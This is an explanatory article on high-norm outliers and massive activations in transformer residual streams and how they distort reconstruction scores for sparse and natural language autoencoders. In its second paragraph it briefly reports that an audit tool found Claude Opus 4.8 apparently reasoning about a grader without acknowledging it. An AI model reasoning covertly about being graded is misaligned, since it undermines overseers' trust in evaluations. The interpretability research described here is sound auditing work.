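# High-norm outliers in transformer residual streams and what they do to reconstruction scores

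## Residual streams, activation lengths and reconstruction scores

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. Interpretability researchers study the vectors to work out what a model is computing. Some of their tools turn a vector into something a person can read, such as a handful of labelled components or a paragraph of English. Researchers usually judge the result by rebuilding the original vector from it and measuring how close the copy is. A few vectors, and a few entries within them, hold values tens to thousands of times larger than the rest. These are called high-norm outliers, because a vector's norm is its length. They can make a poor copy look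 nearly perfect or a fairly good one look very bad.

Developers now use tools that describe activations in English when they audit a model before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions a case from the training of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers using such a tool found places where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although the prompt never mentioned grading and the model's output never acknowledged it. Anyone acting on such a finding will want to know how far to trust the description, and a reconstruction score is often the first number available.

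### The running sum

A token's list of numbers starts as its embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token during training. Each layer contains two sublayers: attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each sublayer adds an update to the vector without overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus all the updates so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing, and a layer can pass information to a much later layer by adding it along a direction that the layers in between leave unchanged. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

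An activation $x$ is the vector of one token at one layer. Its length is $\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Dividing $x$ by its length gives its direction. In a toy model with two coordinates, the activation (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8).

Activation lengths tend to grow with depth. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, attribute this to the way each layer adds its update to the stream. By Pythagoras' theorem, an update at right angles to the stream lengthens it, and an update that points partly the same way lengthens it more. Only updates that point against the stream can shorten it, and a long run of those is unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions. In their experiments, the streams of ordinary transformers grew up to 120 times longer than those of an architecture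 they designed to keep length and direction separate.

### What normalization removes

According to *DepthBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use their depth, most current language models put a normalization step in front of each sublayer. Writing $f$ for the sublayer, the update is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)).$$

The usual choice of normalization today is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

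$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \odot g = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} \odot g, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}.$$

Here $g$ is a learned list of gains, one per coordinate, and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. If $x$ becomes a hundred times longer, its root mean square becomes a hundred times larger, and the two factors cancel. With all gains at 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.85, 1.13).

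RMSNorm is a simpler version of the older LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that LayerNorm worked because of the division and that the subtraction contributed little. Their experiments supported this, as RMSNorm performed comparably and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent. With either method, a sublayer receives the direction of the activation and almost no information about its length.

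In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Random pairs seldom include an extreme outlier, so the figure mostly describes ordinary tokens.

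Length still matters, though, because each sublayer receives a normalized copy of the stream but adds its output to the raw stream. An update of length 10, at right angles to the stream, rotates a stream of length 20 by about 27 degrees and a stream of length 1,000 by about 0.6 degrees. Figliolia and Millidge point out that the sublayer cannot adjust for this, since normalization has already removed the length information. A token with a massive activation (an extreme value in a few fixed coordinates, found on only a few tokens) therefore changes direction very little in later layers unless one of them adds an equally large update.

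### Two ways to rebuild an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use this form:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$, computes one number for each feature (dictionary entry), keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its feature's direction, sums the results and adds $b$ back. Training adjusts the matrices and $b$ to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. In the SAEs that Naihin and Stambler trained on the open model Qwen3-8B, about 80 active features, out of 65,536, represent the 4,096 numbers of an activation. A person or another language model labels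 each feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) puts English where the SAE has its list of active features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activation in the slot where a word's embedding would normally go, inside a fixed prompt, and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the passages, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its final vector into $\hat{x}$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the squared error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller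 error. Both copies first practise on summaries of the source text by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Without that warm start, some early runs drifted into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. (In this NLA every activation has its length set to 1 before anything else happens, which changes what its scores can detect.)

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an activation, so a text explanation can't be checked directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, proposes judging an explanation by whether someone can reconstruct the activation from it alone. Eighty features or a few hundred words are too few to copy out thousands of numbers, so an accurate $\hat{x}$ means that they carry a good deal of information about $x$.

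A high reconstruction score does not show that an explanation is true. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry, yet explain nothing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue similarly that an NLA's sentence can contain enough to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. There is some evidence that reconstruction can improve while the text becomes less informative. Bazzani and Mossing tracked, over the course of training, several tests of what NLA text reveals. Scores on two of them, one about the technique behind a maths answer and the other about the period in which an author wrote, rose early and then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

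These objections all apply even if the score measures reconstruction properly. Outliers in the data cast doubt on that too, because of how the scores work.

### Four scores

Let $x_t$ be the activation of token $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ its reconstruction, and $\bar{x}$ the mean activation over all $N$ tokens. Mean squared error (MSE), the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) are

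$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}.$$

Cosine similarity compares one activation with its reconstruction, and researchers usually report the average over tokens:

$$\cos(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|}.$$

If the activation is $x = (3, 4)$ and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (4, 3)$, each coordinate is off by 1, so the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96.

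Computing FVU also requires the other tokens, since a single vector has no variance. Suppose the mean activation is (2, 2) and the tokens lie at an average squared distance of 5 from it, as $x$ does. If the average squared error is 2, then FVU is 2/5 = 0.4 and FVE is 0.6.

An FVE of 1 means that every reconstruction is exact. An FVE of 0 means that the tool does no better than answering (2, 2) for every input. A negative FVE means that it does worse than that constant answer, and FVE has no lower limit. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) makes the same point about FVU, which exceeds 1 whenever the squared error is larger than the variance. Doubling the reconstruction to (8, 6) is enough to make FVE negative. The squared error becomes 25 + 4 = 29, which gives an FVU of 5.8 and an FVE of −4.8 if the other tokens fare the same, although the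 cosine similarity is still 0.96.

FVU divides MSE by the variance because MSE has no natural scale. As *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes, MSE varies a lot between layers and between models, since later layers tend to have longer activations. If every activation and reconstruction became ten times longer, MSE would rise a hundredfold and FVU would not change. As a rough benchmark, the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. An FVE of 0.7 means that 30 percent of the squared distance from the mean remains as error, not that the text covers 70 percent of what the activation encodes.

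Papers also differ in how they compute "variance explained". Gao and colleagues report a normalized MSE, which is the same as FVU, but they first rescale each activation to length 1, which removes differences in length between tokens. Naihin and Stambler keep the original lengths. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead of its mean square, so a tool whose reconstructions were all off by the same fixed vector would get a perfect score of 1. These choices may not change the score much for ordinary activations, but they matter more when a few activations are hundreds of times longer than the others, because FVU sums squared distances over all tokens before dividing.

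Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between an activation and its reconstruction, so a reconstruction ten times too long can still score 1. The angle is measured from the origin, whereas FVE uses the mean as its baseline.

The scores can therefore disagree badly. On the same tokens, FVE can be far below zero while cosine similarity is near 1, because stretching a vector doesn't change its cosine similarity. A standard SAE that Naihin and Stambler trained had an FVE of 0.77 overall but −184 on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, which it reconstructed at 9.5 times their length. FVE can also be near 1 while the reconstruction misses much of the activation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the variance but failed to explain 33 percent of the variance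 outside one direction.

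## Outlier dimensions, massive activations and high-norm tokens

Researchers use the word "outlier" for at least three different things inside a transformer. The residual stream activations for a passage at one layer form a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. An outlier dimension is a column whose values are far larger than those in the other columns on many or all tokens. A massive activation is a single very large value, in one of a few fixed columns and on one of a few tokens. A high-norm token is a row whose vector is many times longer than the median vector at that layer.

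Outlier dimensions, massive activations and high-norm tokens often occur together, but they affect a reconstruction score differently. An outlier dimension mostly shifts the mean activation, and a massive activation mostly inflates the variance.

### Shifting the mean or inflating the variance

Suppose a coordinate equals $M$ on a fraction $p$ of all tokens and 0 on the rest. Then

$$\text{mean} = pM, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)M^2.$$

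A coordinate that is 180 on every token has a mean of 180 and a variance of 0. If it is instead 2,500 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its mean is only 2.5 but its variance is about 6,244. The total variance of 4,096 ordinary coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.4 each is about 655, so this one coordinate could supply about 90 percent of the variance of the whole activation.

FVU's denominator is the variance around the mean activation, so a constant coordinate adds nothing to it, however large the coordinate is. The coordinate need not add to the error either, because an SAE can store the constant in its learned offset. A massive activation makes the denominator much bigger, so errors on ordinary tokens raise FVU less. Cosine similarity does not subtract the mean, so a large constant coordinate affects it on every token, while a massive activation affects it only on the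 few tokens that have one.

Real coordinates often both shift the mean and add variance. For example, a coordinate that equals 20 on three-quarters of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 15 and a variance of 75. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) drew this distinction in *All Bark and No Bite*, when they asked which coordinates dominate comparisons between activations. In the last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one of the 768 coordinates averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Subtracting the mean did not stop the dominant coordinates in that layer from dominating, because they also varied so much between tokens.

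### From BERT to LLaMA2

Earlier studies had found that many of a transformer's weights can be deleted with little harm. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found an exception in BERT, an early language model trained to fill in blanked-out words. They searched the normalization step at the end of each layer for coordinates whose learned gain and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates, 308 and 381, qualified. Zeroing their gains and offsets in all 12 layers changed only 48 numbers but raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing the same number of gains and offsets for randomly chosen ordinary coordinates gave a loss of 2.31.

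These were outlier dimensions in the strict sense, since up to 95 percent of tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text had abnormally large values in them. Which dimensions become outliers seems to depend on chance during training. Two published versions of BERT-base with the same architecture had outliers in different dimensions and with opposite signs.

Later in 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to five "rogue dimensions" could dominate cosine similarity in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They also plotted the most variable coordinate in each model and found that its value often depended on whether the token was a full stop or the first token of the passage. In hindsight, some of these coordinates may have owed their variance to massive activations. A statistic averaged over tokens can be the same for a coordinate that is moderately large everywhere and one that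 is extremely large only at the start of each passage.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found outliers while shrinking models by quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. The simplest 8-bit scheme scales the numbers so that the largest absolute value becomes 127, then rounds each one to the nearest whole number. If the largest value is 60, neighbouring levels are 60/127 ≈ 0.47 apart, so every value within about 0.24 of zero becomes zero. A few large values can therefore erase much of the information in the others.

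They counted a coordinate as an outlier feature if its size reached at least 6, in at least 25 percent of layers and on at least 6 percent of token positions. These thresholds were practical choices. Quality stopped suffering once they kept every coordinate with a value of 6 or more in 16-bit precision, and they set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, had exactly one outlier feature. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a passage of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, and every one of them was in the same 6 coordinates. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of token positions affected jumped from 35 to 75 percent and the share of layers from 65 to 100 percent. (Plotted against how well the models predicted text, the rise was smooth.)

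Almost every outlier feature was either always positive or always negative. A coordinate that is large on 75 percent of tokens and always has the same sign has a mean far from zero, so these outliers mostly shift the mean. Their sizes are hard to compare with those in later work because Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the matrix multiplications inside each sublayer. Most current models normalize these inputs first, so a value of 6 there is not equivalent to a value of 6 in the raw residual stream.

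Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the raw residual stream in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They counted a value as massive if its size exceeded 100 and was at least roughly 1,000 times the layer's median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence gave about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four were massive. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. All the massive values were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. A passage without a full stop or newline had only two. The massive values appeared suddenly at layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and barely depended on the text. Over 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

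Among other models, LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2 had massive activations only on the first token. Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B also had them on punctuation and on some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations differ from the outlier features that quantization researchers had found. Massive activations are individual numbers at particular coordinates on very few tokens, whereas an outlier feature is a whole column that is large on most tokens. They applied the 2022 thresholds to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features respectively, none of them in a coordinate with massive activations.

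That check shows that coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B are unremarkable on most of the text, but it doesn't show that massive activations and outlier features have separate causes. To qualify as an outlier feature, a coordinate has to be large on 6 percent of tokens, which is about 246 tokens in a 4,096-token passage. The model's massive activations fall on two tokens, so these coordinates could only have qualified if they had also been large on hundreds of others. LLaMA2-13B offers a hint that the two phenomena are connected, because coordinate 2100, which carries one of its massive activations, is also where other researchers had found an outlier weight in the normalization layers, much like those in BERT.

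### Long vectors

A massive activation usually makes its token a high-norm token. If the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B are on the same token, as seems likely, that token has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{2622^2 + 1547^2} \approx 3044.$$

The model's median value is 0.2, and only about one in ten values exceeds 0.6, so an ordinary token with 4,096 coordinates should have a length of around 25. The outlier token is therefore more than a hundred times longer, and two coordinates account for nearly all of its length.

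A vector can also be long because many of its coordinates are fairly large. A 2026 survey of open models lists a token in Gemma-2-2B whose largest value is 2,992 and whose median value is 50.5. At least half of its 2,304 coordinates are therefore 50.5 or larger, and those alone would give it a length of more than 1,700.

Delisle and Tan tested three cutoffs for removing high-norm tokens in Qwen3-8B on 128-token passages, discarding tokens whose norm was more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same share of tokens, about 0.8 percent, so almost no token had a norm between 5 and 20 times the median. The gap was narrower at layer 30, where the cutoff of 20 removed nothing.

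The outliers amount to about one token per 128-token passage, or about 0.78 percent of tokens. At layer 7, the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 99.7 percent of the variance with these high-norm tokens included and 2.9 percent without them.

### Sizes and places in current models

Most of the early work covered only a few models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest absolute activation in each of 24 open models from eight families, measured on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens). These maximums ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. In 22 of the 24 models, the maximum was in the residual stream.

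Parameter count is a poor predictor of these maxima. Larger models in a family usually have larger maxima, but the maximum for Gemma-3-27B is about 20 times that for Qwen3-32B (35,328). There is no consistent trend across generations either. Maxima rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, then fell to hundreds or low thousands in Qwen3.5, but rose sharply from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, had maxima 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size in the same family. This comparison covers only two pairs of models, which may also differ in training.

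Chen and colleagues count 20 of the 24 models as having massive activations in the 2024 sense. I would treat the count as approximate.

The test takes the median over the token's own coordinates, whereas Sun and colleagues took it over all the values at that layer. A high-norm vector with many fairly large coordinates raises its own median. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails for this reason, with a largest value of 7,968 against a median of 13.9, and might pass the original test. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B count as passing, although their listed figures fall short of the 1,000-fold ratio.

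The maxima jump in an early or middle layer and then stay high in LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but grow gradually with depth in Gemma and Qwen3.5. The same contrast appears on the start token, a special marker that many models place before the text. In GPT-2 small, the massive activation on this token is in coordinate 447. It jumps at layer 2 and reaches about 3,000, while later tokens have values about a hundred times smaller. Llama 3.2 3B also has a jump, at layer 1, but to a lower value. Gemma 2 2B takes nearly all of its layers to bring coordinate 334 up to a similar size.

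| Model | Coordinates | Largest values | Tokens affected | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 308, 381 | Abnormally large after normalization | Up to 95% | 308 in most layers, 381 in 7–10 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model (2022) | 6 coordinates | 6 or more, after normalization | About 75% | All |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | 2,622 and 1,547 | First token, first full stop or newline | 2–30 of 32 |
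| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | 1,264 and 781 | First token | From 4 of 40 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | 7,100 and 5,296 | First token, punctuation, words such as "and" | Most middle layers |
| GPT-2 small | 447 | About 3,000 | Start token | From 2 of 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | About 3,000 | Start token | Grows through the layers |
| Qwen3-8B | Not listed | 17,664 | About 0.8%, in 128-token passages | Long tokens at 7, 18 and 30 |

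Because so many outliers are at the start of the text, a common precaution is to leave out the first token when computing a score. Whether this is enough depends on the model. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, PC1's share of the variance fell from 96.7 to 3.9 percent in GPT-2 and from 96.6 to 2.9 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. It fell only from 95.7 to 91.6 percent in Pythia-1.4B and from 99.9 to 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, so other tokens must carry much of the variance in those two models. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B without its start marker, PC1 still accounted for 91 percent of the variance after they dropped the first token.

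The choice of layer matters more in some newer hybrid models, which replace most of their attention layers with linear attention. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the largest value of the token that received the most attention in each passage through the layers of such hybrids. The value peaked just before each full-attention layer. In ten test models with one full-attention layer in every twelve, the peak fell immediately before a full-attention layer in at least 99.4 percent of cases.

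Between peaks, the value was higher when full-attention layers were more frequent. With one full-attention layer in twelve, it averaged between 5 and 47 percent of the peak height, depending on the model. With one in three, it stayed at 78 percent or more, close to the flat plateau of an ordinary transformer. Su and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5. Neighbouring layers of a hybrid can therefore have outliers of very different sizes, and a difference between their reconstruction scores may reflect this more than the quality of the tool.

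Their training experiments may also help explain the low maxima of Qwen3.5. Adding a gate that can scale down the output of each full-attention layer shrank the peaks sharply without removing them, and Qwen3.5 has such gates.

### Long patches in image models

Some vision transformers, which treat square patches of an image as tokens, also produce a few tokens with very high norms. These tend to be patches of plain background. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) put their share at about 2 percent of patches in DINOv2, a widely used image model from Meta. Their experiments used the 2.37 percent of patches with the highest norms at layer 8, a percentage taken from earlier work by Timothée Darcet and colleagues.

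Labelling a fixed percentage of patches as outliers always selects some, even if none are real outliers. Sun and colleagues had found no massive activations in DINOv2-small, the model Varma and colleagues used, so some of the outlier patches in the Varma study may be ordinary patches with the highest norms. The evidence is stronger for DINOv2-base, the next size up. Delisle and Tan found that its largest patch norm, also at layer 8, was 57 times the median and that PC1 held 96 percent of the variance.

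In the larger CLIP and DINOv2 models that Sun and colleagues examined, massive activations appeared in fixed coordinates, as in language models, but on patches that changed from image to image, so a rule like "skip the first token" would not remove them. A third image model, MAE, had no massive activations at the same model size, but its coordinate 927 was large on every token, so it is an ordinary outlier dimension.

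Developers can largely remove outliers from the patches by giving the model a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. In a version of DINOv2-base with four registers, Delisle and Tan found that the longest patch vector was only 1.7 times the median length and that PC1 accounted for 4 percent of the variance. The massive activations may remain, however. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun and colleagues found them all on a single register.

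## How transformers produce high-norm tokens and what they use them for

Most of a high-norm token's norm comes from a single update near the start of the network. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) followed the largest coordinates of such tokens through Llama and Qwen models. The token starts with an ordinary norm, then the MLP of one early layer, or occasionally two, adds very large values to a few coordinates. The residual stream carries those values through the middle layers until one or a few late sublayers cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP of layer 2 adds the large values and the MLP of layer 31 cancels them.

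*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump in ten open models, always between layers 2 and 7. In Qwen3-4B, the jump stayed at layer 7 for both maths problems and open-ended prose, and for texts of 10 tokens as well as more than 1,000.

### How an MLP writes a massive activation

In most current models, the MLP multiplies two versions of its input together. If $h$ is the normalized activation, the update is

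$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big).$$

$W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each compute thousands of weighted sums of the coordinates of $h$, one for each hidden unit. SiLU, applied to the $W_{\text{gate}}$ sums, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. For each unit, the MLP multiplies the two results and adds the unit's column of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled by that product, to the stream. Since both factors grow with the input, doubling the relevant part of the input can quadruple the output.

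Sun, Canziani and colleagues made this precise by assuming that SiLU leaves its input unchanged. Coordinate $k$ of the update is then a quadratic function of $h$. For the few coordinates that carry massive activations, they found that one direction $s$ (a unit vector) dominates this function, so that

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a constant set by the weights and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$. The second step holds because RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, if we ignore the learned gains. With 4,096 coordinates, an input pointing exactly along $s$ produces $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$, while an input pointing in a random direction produces about $\lambda_k$ on average. The affected coordinates all have nearly the same $s$, which explains why they become large together and in almost fixed proportions.

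In a language model, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Its attention update is therefore the same linear function in every text, and that function turns it towards $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every item in the vocabularies of seven models as the first token, and more than 98 percent developed massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 out of 32,000 did. Most of the exceptions were rare characters that the model had probably seldom seen in training. The tokens that developed massive activations in first position rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and newlines can, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and so go through nearly the same linear function.

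### One input channel

The derivation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues assumes that SiLU leaves its input unchanged, in which case the input and output would have a cosine similarity of 1 and equal lengths. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in six models in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. LLaMA2-7B came fairly close, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 and an output 0.81 times as long as the input. The corresponding figures were 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B. Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption holds approximately in only one of the six models. That cutoff is debatable, since a DeepSeek model derived from Llama scored 0.92 and 0.77, but the assumption clearly fails for the two Qwen models. The derivation therefore seems to apply to only a small number of models.

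Mao and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't require the assumption. They found that in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the MLP's input for the first token had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894, which they call the massive activation gating channel. No other coordinate of that input exceeded 2 in absolute value. In the example they show, later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in coordinate 894.

In a test that fed the MLP random vectors, the output had massive activations when the largest value in the input was swapped into coordinate 894, but not when it was swapped into coordinate 0 or 1742. Drawing the random values from distributions with larger extremes raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400.

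The mathematics follows from letting one input coordinate $i$ take a large value $x$ while the others stay fixed. Each unit's gate input is then roughly its gate weight for that coordinate times $x$. If $x$ is positive, SiLU passes the units with positive gate weights and shuts off those with negative ones. Both factors in the product are proportional to $x$, so

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j \omega_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}\, W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}\, \|W_{\text{down}}^{(:,j)}\| & \text{if } W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)} > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

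where $\omega_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, rescaled to length 1. For coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single unit accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of the squared coefficients $\alpha_j^2$. That unit's column is itself concentrated on the coordinates that carry the massive activations. The massive activation is thus close to a fixed vector stored in the model's weights, multiplied by $x^2$.

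Each of the other five models also had one gating channel, but two or three columns of similar shape contributed to the effect. In some models the gating channel had to be strongly negative. Mao and colleagues do not explain why a particular channel becomes the gating channel during training.

### What normalization contributes

The learned gains in the normalization before the MLP help trigger the jump in norm. Shi and colleagues measured the output of this normalization at every layer of Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the first token had about the same norm as the others, but at layer 7 its norm was much larger. RMSNorm gives all tokens the same norm before it applies the gains, so the difference must come from the gains. The first token's largest values were in coordinates with large gains.

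They then removed parts of that layer. Without the normalization before the MLP, the first token's massive activation was much smaller but still present. Without the MLP, the first token's activation still grew in the middle layers, but the growth faded in deeper layers. They conclude that the MLP produces and sustains the massive activation, while the normalization affects its size.

### Through the middle layers

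A massive activation stays in the residual stream until a later update cancels it. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the middle sublayers' updates to the affected coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the activations themselves. Different first tokens also end up nearly identical. In LLaMA2-7B, tokens with massive activations are quite different before the jump, but their cosine similarity approaches 1 after it.

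The late cancellation is less well understood. Shi and colleagues observed that the first token in Qwen3-4B acquires massive activations again in the last two layers, but they did not explain why.

Su and colleagues suggest that the hybrid linear-attention models write and then cancel massive activations around each full-attention layer. Deleting the four largest values at the input of every full-attention layer reduced mean accuracy by 21.9 to 63.6 percent, depending on the model. These results suggest that the massive activations mainly serve attention.

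### From a constant vector to an attention sink

Attention computes three vectors from each token's normalized activation: a query, a key and a value. A token's score for another token is the dot product of its query with the other token's key. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. Because the weights add up to 1, a token has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning.

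The average massive activations in LLaMA2-7B show how a long vector becomes a sink. The two largest are about 2,557 and −1,507. On a single token they give a length of about 2,968, and normalization rescales this to $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. The two values become 55 and −32.5. The token's other 4,094 coordinates, with a combined length of around 25, shrink to about 0.5. Ignoring the gains, the key is

$$k \approx 55\, w_{1415} - 32.5\, w_{2533},$$

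where $w_{1415}$ and $w_{2533}$ are the rows of the key matrix for those two coordinates. The rows are fixed weights, so the key is nearly the same for every text. An attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel in each layer) can then learn queries that score highly against this one key.

A sink token can receive most of the attention without a very high attention score before the softmax. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B these scores were mostly negative between ordinary tokens and slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. For example, if a hundred ordinary tokens each score −4 and the sink scores 1, the sink receives about 60 percent of the attention.

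The sink's value vector is also nearly constant, so attending to it adds almost the same vector to every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as a bias, a constant that the model adds whatever the input. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that this vector is often close to zero, in which case the head adds almost nothing.

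*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) tests this "do nothing" role on a small artificial task. Tokens that had to stay unchanged gave 99.29 percent of their attention to a sink, while tokens that had to become zero gave it 1.22 percent. Setting the sink's value to zero left the error at 0.019, but redirecting attention from the sink to the other tokens raised it to 0.144.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

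The clearest evidence that trained models depend on massive activations comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues. They changed only the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, once, at the layer where these first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, and accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
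|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

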